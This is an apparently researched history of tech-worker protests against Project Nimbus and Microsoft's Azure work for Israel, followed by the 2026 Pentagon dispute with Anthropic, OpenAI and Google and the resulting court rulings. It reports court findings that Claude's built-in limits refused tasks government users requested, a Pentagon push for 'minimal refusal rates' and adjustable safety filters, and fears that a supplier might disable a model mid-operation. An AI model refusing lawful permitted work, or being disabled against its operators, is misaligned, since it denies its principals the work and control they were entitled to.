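Google has told journalists and its own staff that its usual terms of service govern Nimbus. Those terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious harm. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government overview of the contract, which says that only "adjusted" terms apply and that the government may use any service in the companies' catalogues. Before Google bid, one of its lawyers had warned executives that they would have to accept a non-negotiable contract, which Israel could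 later change without Google's agreement. Google told The Intercept that nothing had changed, but would not discuss the adjusted terms. Israel's finance ministry says they are confidential.

Journalists obtained more of the contract in October 2025. It bars the companies from suspending Israel's access even if Israel breaks their terms of service, according to reporting collected by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The companies also agreed to use a secret code to alert Israel if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over its data (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

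Israeli officials had written these controls to guard against boycotts and other threats they foresaw. In the two-firm example, a ministry had to persuade each firm not to refuse, but Israel made both firms give up the right to refuse before their employees had organised.

### Sit-ins at Google

In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California to protest against Nimbus. Google dismissed 28 people within days (Werdmuller, 2024, *No tech for apartheid is within its rights to protest*). It is unclear whether any labour board or court has ruled on the dismissals.

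Neither company has announced any change to the contract since then. The adjusted terms are secret, so an unannounced change is possible, but there is no sign of one. On the scale used in this history, the campaign had no effect on the military's work.

### The campaign at Microsoft

The campaigners at Microsoft called themselves No Azure for Apartheid, after the company's cloud service. Hossam Nasr, an engineer who helped start the group, organised a vigil on the Microsoft campus in October 2024 for people killed in Gaza. The company fired him by phone the next day, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*.

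In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then check the results against its own AI targeting systems. According to Fortune's summary of the findings, the military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that two reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. Protesters interrupted speeches at its developer conference that month.

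On 6 August 2025 The Guardian published a much more specific account, described in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). The Guardian alleged that since 2022 Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence service, had used a separate area of Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinian mobile phone calls a day. Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

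Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The protests then grew more confrontational. Employees, former employees and local activists set up a camp at the company's headquarters, and late in August protesters occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed two of the employees involved, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

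### What Microsoft cut off

On 25 September Brad Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. The investigators had used Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, and had not opened the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

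The decision left most of Microsoft's relationship with the ministry in place. Microsoft's final report of June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation. It also still helps defend Israel against cyberattacks. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained in May 2026 that Microsoft had not said exactly which services it had suspended.

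Unit 8200 appears to have moved its recordings before Microsoft acted. The data left the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to reporting republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. If the transfer took place, the surveillance work moved to one of the two companies that had reportedly given up the right to cut Israel off. The move may have delayed the unit, but nobody outside the military has shown that it did.

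The investigation had more lasting effects inside Microsoft. The company promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, and to review them again when political conditions change. It also gave employees a way to report misuse of its technology anonymously. These measures changed its terms for such work, although Microsoft's own managers decide how to apply them.

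Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after the company examined whether the branch had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several other managers also left. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* adds that some employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists there. Employees were therefore on both sides of the dispute, and those closest to the work had reasons to support it.

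### Why did Microsoft act when Google and Amazon did not?

Smith wrote that Microsoft made the decision because it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, a principle he said it had applied in every country for more than two decades. He thanked The Guardian for its reporting but did not credit the protesters.

The timing supports the view that documentary evidence mattered most. Months of protest and the Associated Press report had led only to the finding in May that Microsoft's terms had not been broken. The Guardian then identified the unit, the kind of data and where Microsoft stored it, and Microsoft disabled the services within seven weeks. Microsoft said that the newspaper's "additional and precise allegations" justified another review.

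Amazon has since faced a similar allegation. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers early in the war, to analyse them with the company's face-recognition software. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* quotes Amazon's reply that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. This does not rule out an inquiry, since Microsoft found its evidence without reading its customer's files. The report is only weeks old, and Amazon may still investigate.

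Even if Amazon confirmed the allegation, its contract might prevent it from acting. Microsoft said it had a standard commercial relationship with the ministry, under terms that forbade mass surveillance, so it could disable the services by enforcing rules the ministry had already accepted. Google and Amazon reportedly cannot suspend Israel's access even if it breaches their terms. They could still break the contract and face the consequences in court, but that would cost them far more than enforcing its own terms cost Microsoft.

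However, the contract's wording does not fully excuse the companies, because Google's executives knew before they bid that Israel would dictate the terms. The contract helps to explain why the companies did not act after 2021, but they signed it because the business was valuable. Google's lawyer had called the project strategic, and its sales staff believed it was the largest government purchase of public cloud services in the world.

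The location of the data probably also mattered. Unit 8200's recordings were in the Netherlands, which exposed Microsoft to European privacy law. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Globes reports that Microsoft was worried about legal risks in Europe, though Smith did not mention them.

Investors had little to do with Microsoft's decision to turn off the services. In December 2025, more than two months after the services were turned off, shareholders rejected a proposal that the company assess how well its human rights checks worked (The National, 2026). Managers may have acted partly to forestall the vote, but nobody has produced evidence of that. Critical press coverage alone cannot explain why the outcome differed from that of Nimbus, because journalists had published damaging documents about Nimbus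 for years. The Guardian's article had more effect because it described conduct that Microsoft's rules clearly prohibited.

The number of protesters explains even less. More than 500 people at two companies signed the Nimbus letter without changing the contract, while Microsoft acted after a campaign at one company. Globes says about 15,000 current and former employees protested at Microsoft in May 2025. That looks far too high, since journalists described protests and dismissals involving much smaller groups. In These Times, which sympathises with the campaigns, calls the protesters a small fraction of the industry's workforce.

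Microsoft's employees probably still contributed. The company said it had begun its first review in response to concerns from employees and the public, so their protests helped to prompt it. But the protesters could not establish the facts without evidence, and whoever leaked the documents may have influenced Microsoft more than hundreds of signatures did.

### Did dismissals deter protest?

Dismissals removed some of the people most willing to act first. In Granovetter's model, the start of a protest can depend on such people. The dismissals also left the campaigns with fewer people who could talk to colleagues every day and learn about contracts from the inside. By September 2025, about a dozen Microsoft employees had lost their jobs or been arrested over the protests, according to The New Arab.

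It is hard to measure how many others stayed silent as a result, because people who decide not to protest leave no record. Fear of retaliation had kept the 2021 signers anonymous years before the sit-ins. At Microsoft, the dismissals did not end the campaign. The largest protests took place ten months after Nasr lost his job, and former employees joined them. *In These Times* reports that many people dismissed for such protests were still organising years later.

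Dismissal also does not deter people who have decided to leave. Domani's *La protesta pro Gaza di un lavoratore Microsoft* describes how a worker at a Microsoft data centre in Italy resigned in June 2026 and emailed thousands of colleagues to accuse the company of complicity in genocide. Google also discouraged such people through an agreement that bound employees for life not to disparage the company. Breese reports that in November 2026 a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce this agreement against former employees who criticised Google. This followed public criticism from Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who had resigned over Google's military work. The concession makes it safer to speak after leaving, but does not protect people who protest while employed.

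### Should a supplier restrict an ally at war?

Israel's defenders can object that an elected government needed this intelligence after Hamas killed about 1,200 people and took hostages. The Jerusalem Post reports that the military used Amazon's face recognition partly to identify hostages, and Microsoft gave emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after the attack. A supplier that withdraws during a war could cause deaths, and its employees are not accountable to Israeli voters.

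Microsoft's decision is easier to defend against this objection than the campaigners' full demand. The company enforced a rule that applied to every customer, after giving the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate, and kept supplying other services. The campaigners wanted Microsoft to end all work for the Israeli military, including work that broke no rule. They can answer that the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded had no say in electing the government that recorded them.

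### The contracts in late 2026

In August, on the anniversary of the headquarters camp, No Azure for Apartheid was still demanding a complete break, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Israel's defence ministry is due to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. Globes estimates that defence units have already moved a significant part of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as office software.

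The objections to Nimbus have also spread beyond the two companies' staff. In June 2026 Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026) reported that many students had walked out of a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at an American university. But Israel's military now depends less on Microsoft, which proved willing to enforce its terms, and more on the Nimbus suppliers than it did before Microsoft's restriction.

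Israel may eventually want to depend less on foreign technology companies. In November its AI chief, Erez Askal, called dependence on foreign suppliers of AI risky and said the country needed its own data centres, according to The Jerusalem Post. Askal may have had reasons other than Microsoft's decision for the warning, but campaigns by employees abroad would affect Israel less if it ran its own systems.

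## What happened in 2026 when the Pentagon pressed AI companies one at a time?

Israel secured control over Project Nimbus before employees of Google and Amazon organised against the contract. When the US Department of War sought similar control over AI in 2026, it was already buying from companies that set their own limits. Biddle reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had each signed a contract in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for the armed forces. In 2026 the department wanted their models on its classified networks for any lawful purpose.

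### The demand and the case for it

In a strategy memo dated 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July (Department of War, 2026). He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he wanted the newest ones within 30 days of their public release. He also wanted systems in which officials could quickly replace one company's component with another's, which would make the department less dependent on any one supplier.

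In a January speech, Hegseth dismissed AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After Anthropic refused his terms, he said American forces would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*.

These remarks have a serious argument behind them. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws, and officers answer to a chain of command, but nobody elects the managers who write a company's usage policy. A commander also needs to know that software will work in battle, and cannot wait for a supplier's lawyers to decide whether a task breaks their rules. Even Sam Altman, whose company had its own red lines, wrote that "It should be the government making the key decisions about society", IT-Online reported.

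Anthropic's defenders could answer that the law left much open. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* concluded that existing laws against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the department can change many of the rules itself. Congress was far from closing those loopholes in late April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Where the department writes its own rules, "lawful" is a weaker check than the appeal to voters and Congress suggests. The department could also buy from another company, so its right to set military policy did not in itself justify punishing a company that declined its terms.

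### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model available on the systems the military used for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and operations. The Pentagon therefore depended more on Anthropic than on any other AI company, though Anthropic resisted its terms the most.

On 19 February a senior official said the administration was confident that Google and OpenAI would agree to "all lawful use". People familiar with the talks told reporters this was far less certain, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). In the two-firm example, a ministry could win by convincing each firm that the other might give in. A confident public prediction could have that effect even if it was wrong.

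By 23 February xAI had accepted the terms for classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). This gave the department a substitute supplier, though not necessarily an equally good one. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday evening to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude.

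Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the Pentagon threatened either to cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its model, Claude, to military needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the second implied that the military needed a model the first treated as too dangerous to use.

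On Thursday 26 February Anthropic said it would keep its two red lines, on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The administration cancelled Anthropic's contracts and moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude even in their civilian work, which would have threatened Anthropic's sales to large businesses. He later dropped that claim, and a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

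OpenAI reached its own agreement on Friday 27 February, hours after Anthropic's refusal, as Space War reported. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had wanted to calm the dispute, had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and to settle with Anthropic, and opposed the supply-chain designation. The agreement still gave the department another substitute for Claude on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out.

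### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The joint letter from Google and OpenAI employees appeared before Anthropic's deadline expired. It urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to allow their models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers, who said they had no connection with any AI company or political group, verified signatures and let people sign anonymously.

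The table shows how the number of signatures grew. The figures for 28 February come from a blog article, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).

| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, evening | Over 160 | Over 40 | Over 200 | Axios |
| Between 26 and 28 February | Almost 400 | The rest | Over 450 | Engadget |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
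| 10 March | – | – | Nearly 900 | Nolan |

The number of signers later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Most were from Google, but a larger share of OpenAI's staff signed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees, so 573 signers were about 0.3 per cent of its staff. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000, so 93 signers were at least 0.9 per cent.

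Most of the signatures came too late to influence OpenAI's first agreement. Only a little over 200 people had signed by the evening before the deal. Managers at either company also could not learn from the letter what their counterparts were about to sign.

The letter asked executives to refuse the Pentagon's demands, but its signers did not promise to resign, stop work or turn down tasks if the executives accepted. The scientists who boycotted Star Wars had at least promised to take none of its money. Managers could therefore learn little from the letter about how staff would react if their company accepted.

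### The petition to Jeff Dean and the court brief

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, organised the petition that asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same red lines. Press reports counted more than 100 signers, but Turner says about 250 people signed within a day or two, so the reporters may have seen an earlier count.

Turner believed that Google discouraged organising directly in large internal channels, so he posted about the dispute in a DeepMind discussion channel, noted who responded with a heart, and approached those people privately. One post drew more than 125 hearts. The petition sought to protect only Americans from surveillance, matching Anthropic's own red line. Turner later regretted this limit because he had given up part of what he wanted before any negotiation began.

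On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the government. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, put the brief together.

The brief had about one-thirtieth as many signers as the joint letter, but they included Dean. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says he persuaded Dean to sign. He counts 18 signers from DeepMind and says he recruited eight of them. The brief's signers demanded less of their own employers than the letter's signers had, because they could defend a competitor's right to refuse without demanding that Google or OpenAI refuse too.

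### Did the protests make the Pentagon wary of Google?

The best evidence that employees affected the Pentagon's thinking is a New York Times report of 18 March, which Turner quotes. Two people familiar with the talks said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up a military contract in 2018 after protests. A former official said the amicus brief had added to these concerns by reminding officials of the protests. Some officials feared Google might withdraw again even if it agreed to broad military use.

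Such testimony about the buyer's doubts is rare in the history of these protests. It also suggests that the Maven campaign still affected Google's reputation eight years later. But the report relies on anonymous sources, none of whom described a plan or purchase that officials changed because of the brief.

Google signed exactly two months after OpenAI. The officials' doubts may explain some of that delay, but Google was also bargaining over terms. In mid-April it was still pushing for a ban on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026).

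The doubts could also have worked against the employees, because an official who feared that Google would back out had good reason to insist on a contract that gave it no veto, as Israel had done with Nimbus. Google's eventual contract gave it no veto, but no published evidence connects that term with the protests.

### Why did OpenAI revise its contract?

OpenAI published parts of its agreement on 28 February. One clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Critics saw a gap, because a government can buy records of people's movements or purchases from data brokers, and officials might not consider those records private. The Intercept (2026) also objected that OpenAI had released only fragments, so outsiders had to trust its description of the rest.

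On 2 March Altman announced new language that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and specifically covers personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

The Decoder attributes the change to a backlash from staff and customers. OpenAI employees had publicly questioned the deal, and some ChatGPT users had cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Altman had originally written his announcement as a message to staff, which suggests he was trying to reassure them. But the customers left over the same few days, so the timing cannot show which group had more influence.

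The department had its own reason to be accommodating. It had just broken with its main supplier of classified AI and could hardly risk losing the replacement within a week. If it signed the new language, the outcome counts as "terms changed" on the scale used in this history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported on 3 March that, according to Axios, the two sides had not yet formally signed.

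### Google signs

In late April more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. This went further than the February letter, which had objected to two uses. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the signers' warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong place to draw the line.

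The letter reached the press on 27 April, the day Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon. According to Tom's Hardware, Google amended its existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that staff learned of the agreement from news stories shared in group chats. In that day's internal newsletter, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, expressed support for a "consensus" on lawful use of AI but did not mention a deal. A DeepMind researcher said senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in. Such assurances probably weakened the opposition, because employees who believed them had little reason to take risks.

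In February an internal ethics review had led Google to withdraw from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. The reviewers could examine a particular product with an obvious purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single use to examine, and the military may never tell the company how it uses the model.

On 1 May the department announced the agreements with Google and seven other companies. *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* (Hashim, 2026) lists only seven: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection and OpenAI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had said avoiding dependence on one supplier was a priority. No company's employees could now deprive the department of advanced AI by themselves, although the companies were not full substitutes for one another, since Nvidia mainly makes chips and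 Amazon and Microsoft mainly sell cloud computing.

### The OpenAI and Google contracts compared

OpenAI's terms in the table come from the extracts and explanations it published, including the March revision. Google's come from CGTN (2026) and Transformer, which quote a report by The Information, a technology news site. Neither contract is public in full.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
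| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols | "Any lawful governmental purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" for surveillance of Americans, including through bought data | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control |
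| Autonomous weapons | "Will not be used to independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Will not take over decisions that the same rules reserve for a human | No equivalent reported |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must help to adjust them at the government's request |
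| Company's power to object | OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke its terms | No right to control or veto lawful operational decisions |

"Shall not" normally creates a duty in a contract, while "should not" expresses an expectation. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, concluded that Google's wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. If officials used Gemini for mass surveillance that the law allowed, Google could complain but probably couldn't sue for breach of contract. Turner called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Fortune, 2026).

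OpenAI's firmer wording is still open to dispute. Its surveillance clause covers only intentional surveillance and begins by referring to existing law, so the government could argue that the clause forbids little that was previously legal. The weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. If the department dropped its own requirement, the clause as published might no longer forbid anything.

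OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The published extract supports this most clearly for the testing of autonomous systems, where it cites the January 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons. But it gives no date for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control. This difference became important in June, when President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

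Google's wording is broader in one respect, because it mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clause does not. OpenAI relies instead on running its models only in the cloud, saying that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. That restriction may keep its models out of a drone, but it would not stop analysts from using a cloud model to suggest targets for an officer to approve.

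The terms on safety filters may matter more in practice than either company's list of forbidden uses. Filters can make a model refuse a request or alert the company to a suspicious pattern of requests. OpenAI says it can update these systems itself and use them to check that nobody crosses its red lines. Bullock thought Google's contract appeared to require the company to remove any safeguard that prevented a lawful use. The two are not fully comparable, since OpenAI's claim of "full discretion" is its own description and does not appear in the clauses it published.

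Google may have obtained weaker terms because it signed later. OpenAI negotiated just as the department was losing Anthropic, but by late April the department could already turn to OpenAI and xAI. Google's managers may also have cared less about the limits than their employees did. The published evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

### What the released contracts add

In September, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained, many of them heavily redacted. They include OpenAI's agreement of 27 February for classified networks. Under it, OpenAI engineers work alongside government staff and can go to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that direct military operations. The government blacked out the agreement's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders still cannot check how much control OpenAI has over its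 safeguards.

The released papers from Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence about their classified agreements, which the government had not yet released. The OpenAI document predates the March revision, so it can't be used to confirm the new surveillance terms.

Another document led to a dispute over what OpenAI had promised. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract version that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to a contract version with the same number. OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the department had agreed to remove it.

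A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The department later said that the phrase does not appear in any of its active contracts with OpenAI. The later agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted the section's text. This evidence suggests that the department wanted a model that would rarely refuse, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell what it got.

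Under the 2025 contracts, the department was buying expertise as well as software. All four companies agreed to advise it on AI strategy, brief it on the performance of new models and take part in exercises that simulate real situations. Engineers and policy staff would do this work, so the companies would still need willing employees after delivering a model.

### Alex Turner's account

Turner has published the fullest account of opposition inside Google. It is one participant's view, and he openly criticises colleagues who did less than he wanted. He began in January by trying to end Google's sales to immigration authorities, after federal officers had shot people dead in Minneapolis. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic then led him to change his target.

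Turner first looked for help outside Google. On 25 February he was at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and on stage he called the threat to Anthropic an "extortion racket". The association promised to poll its members on a public statement. According to Turner, it never held the poll or made the statement. One of its officers told him it could not act before Anthropic's Friday deadline.

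At Google, Turner thought Dean could stop a deal by threatening to leave. He quietly found several senior employees willing to support Dean, but he did not want the plan to depend on them. He reasoned that Google could offer a few members of a larger group bonuses to stay, and the rest would lose confidence in one another.

Turner also wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for. He used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal that included contract language and a plan for a seven-member review body, which Google's chief scientist would appoint. Google's cloud division would have two seats. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days but could not block it. If executives overruled the body, a yearly report would disclose this to all of Google's AI employees.

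Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner does not disclose what else they discussed. On 1 April he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said a response would take months, and Google signed before he received one.

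Turner infers from the weakness of the contract that Dean never threatened to leave. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because Google might have signed despite such a threat and Turner knows the contract only from published reports. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its model anyway. He argues that Google could then have refused the deal, and that an early show of independence might have encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to form a common front.

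Hassabis, by contrast, argued that Google had a duty to work with democratic governments so that democratic values would prevail, and he maintained that its principles had not changed. Turner replied that Google could have helped those governments while still refusing particular uses. He also pointed out that Hassabis had co-written the 2025 announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance.

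### Who left

Few people are known to have resigned over the agreements. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, left within days of its deal. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

Turner left Google on 9 June and did not join another AI company. Three days later, Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director had resigned over the Pentagon contracts. Turner identifies him as René Mayrhofer, who worked on security for Google's Android phone software. Turner knew of nobody else who had left because of the deal. Sofia Liguori's resignation from DeepMind over Google's military work later became public.

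The people known to have left are a tiny fraction of those who signed letters. Others may have left quietly, and some may have stayed because they needed their salaries or visas, or hoped to influence later decisions. But after Google's managers signed the contract, only a few people left and publicly blamed it. A future threat of mass resignation would be less believable unless the employees making it had committed themselves in advance.

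Dean left Google in August, more than three months after the company signed its Pentagon contract. He has not publicly linked the two. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that no public information showed the contract was the reason. If it was, Dean left too late to affect its terms.

### Replacing Claude

The military kept using Claude after Hegseth announced the ban. In March, as Biddle recounts, The Wall Street Journal reported that American commanders were using it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Amodei, whose company had fought hardest for limits, later said he did not know whether Claude had played any part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

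The department spent the next few months moving to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete. That autumn the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. Anthropic's refusal therefore led the department to replace it after about seven months. The change presumably took money and effort, but the department kept using Claude in the meantime, and there is no public sign that it went without the capability.

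The government also tried to keep this from happening again. In his June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no company could block, disable or weaken an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or substantially change one without approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. An agency that cannot do without such a company may keep using it for up to a year under a waiver. Agencies must also buy advanced models from several suppliers. The memorandum presents these rules as protection for soldiers and for the constitutional chain of command. It forbids unlawful surveillance but does not ban any surveillance that is currently legal.

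## What does US law allow governments, companies and employees to do?

US law gives the government strong powers over its suppliers, restricts agreements between rival companies, and protects employees mainly when they act over their own working conditions. In 2026 two federal courts disagreed about how far the government could go in punishing Anthropic.

### The two designations of Anthropic

On 3 March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its red lines, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Both require the government to first decide that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

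| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What it lets the Secretary bar | The supplier's products in national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons or command of forces | Department contracts with the supplier for information technology, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
| Definition of the risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
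| Main safeguard | An explanation to Congress of the milder measures considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the Secretary may delay in an emergency |
| Court that reviewed it | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's separate demand that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

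### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that three government actions were unlawful retaliation for public criticism: the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's products.

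Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Officials themselves supplied much of the evidence of their motive. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". In a four-page memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company, blamed the growing risk partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

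The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this because the same two limits had applied when the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and no official had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

This reasoning protects a company's criticism more clearly than its refusal to accept a contract term. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), an essay on a law blog, argues that declining a contract term is not speech, although Anthropic's retaliation claim could still succeed. A company that rejected the Pentagon's terms but said nothing publicly would probably have a weaker case.

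Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic its reasons, and a chance to answer them, before acting. Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model once the department is running it. Lin read "adversary" in the statute to mean someone who might secretly sabotage a system, which does not describe a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

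She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the department free to choose another supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

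In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They pointed out that the limits Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

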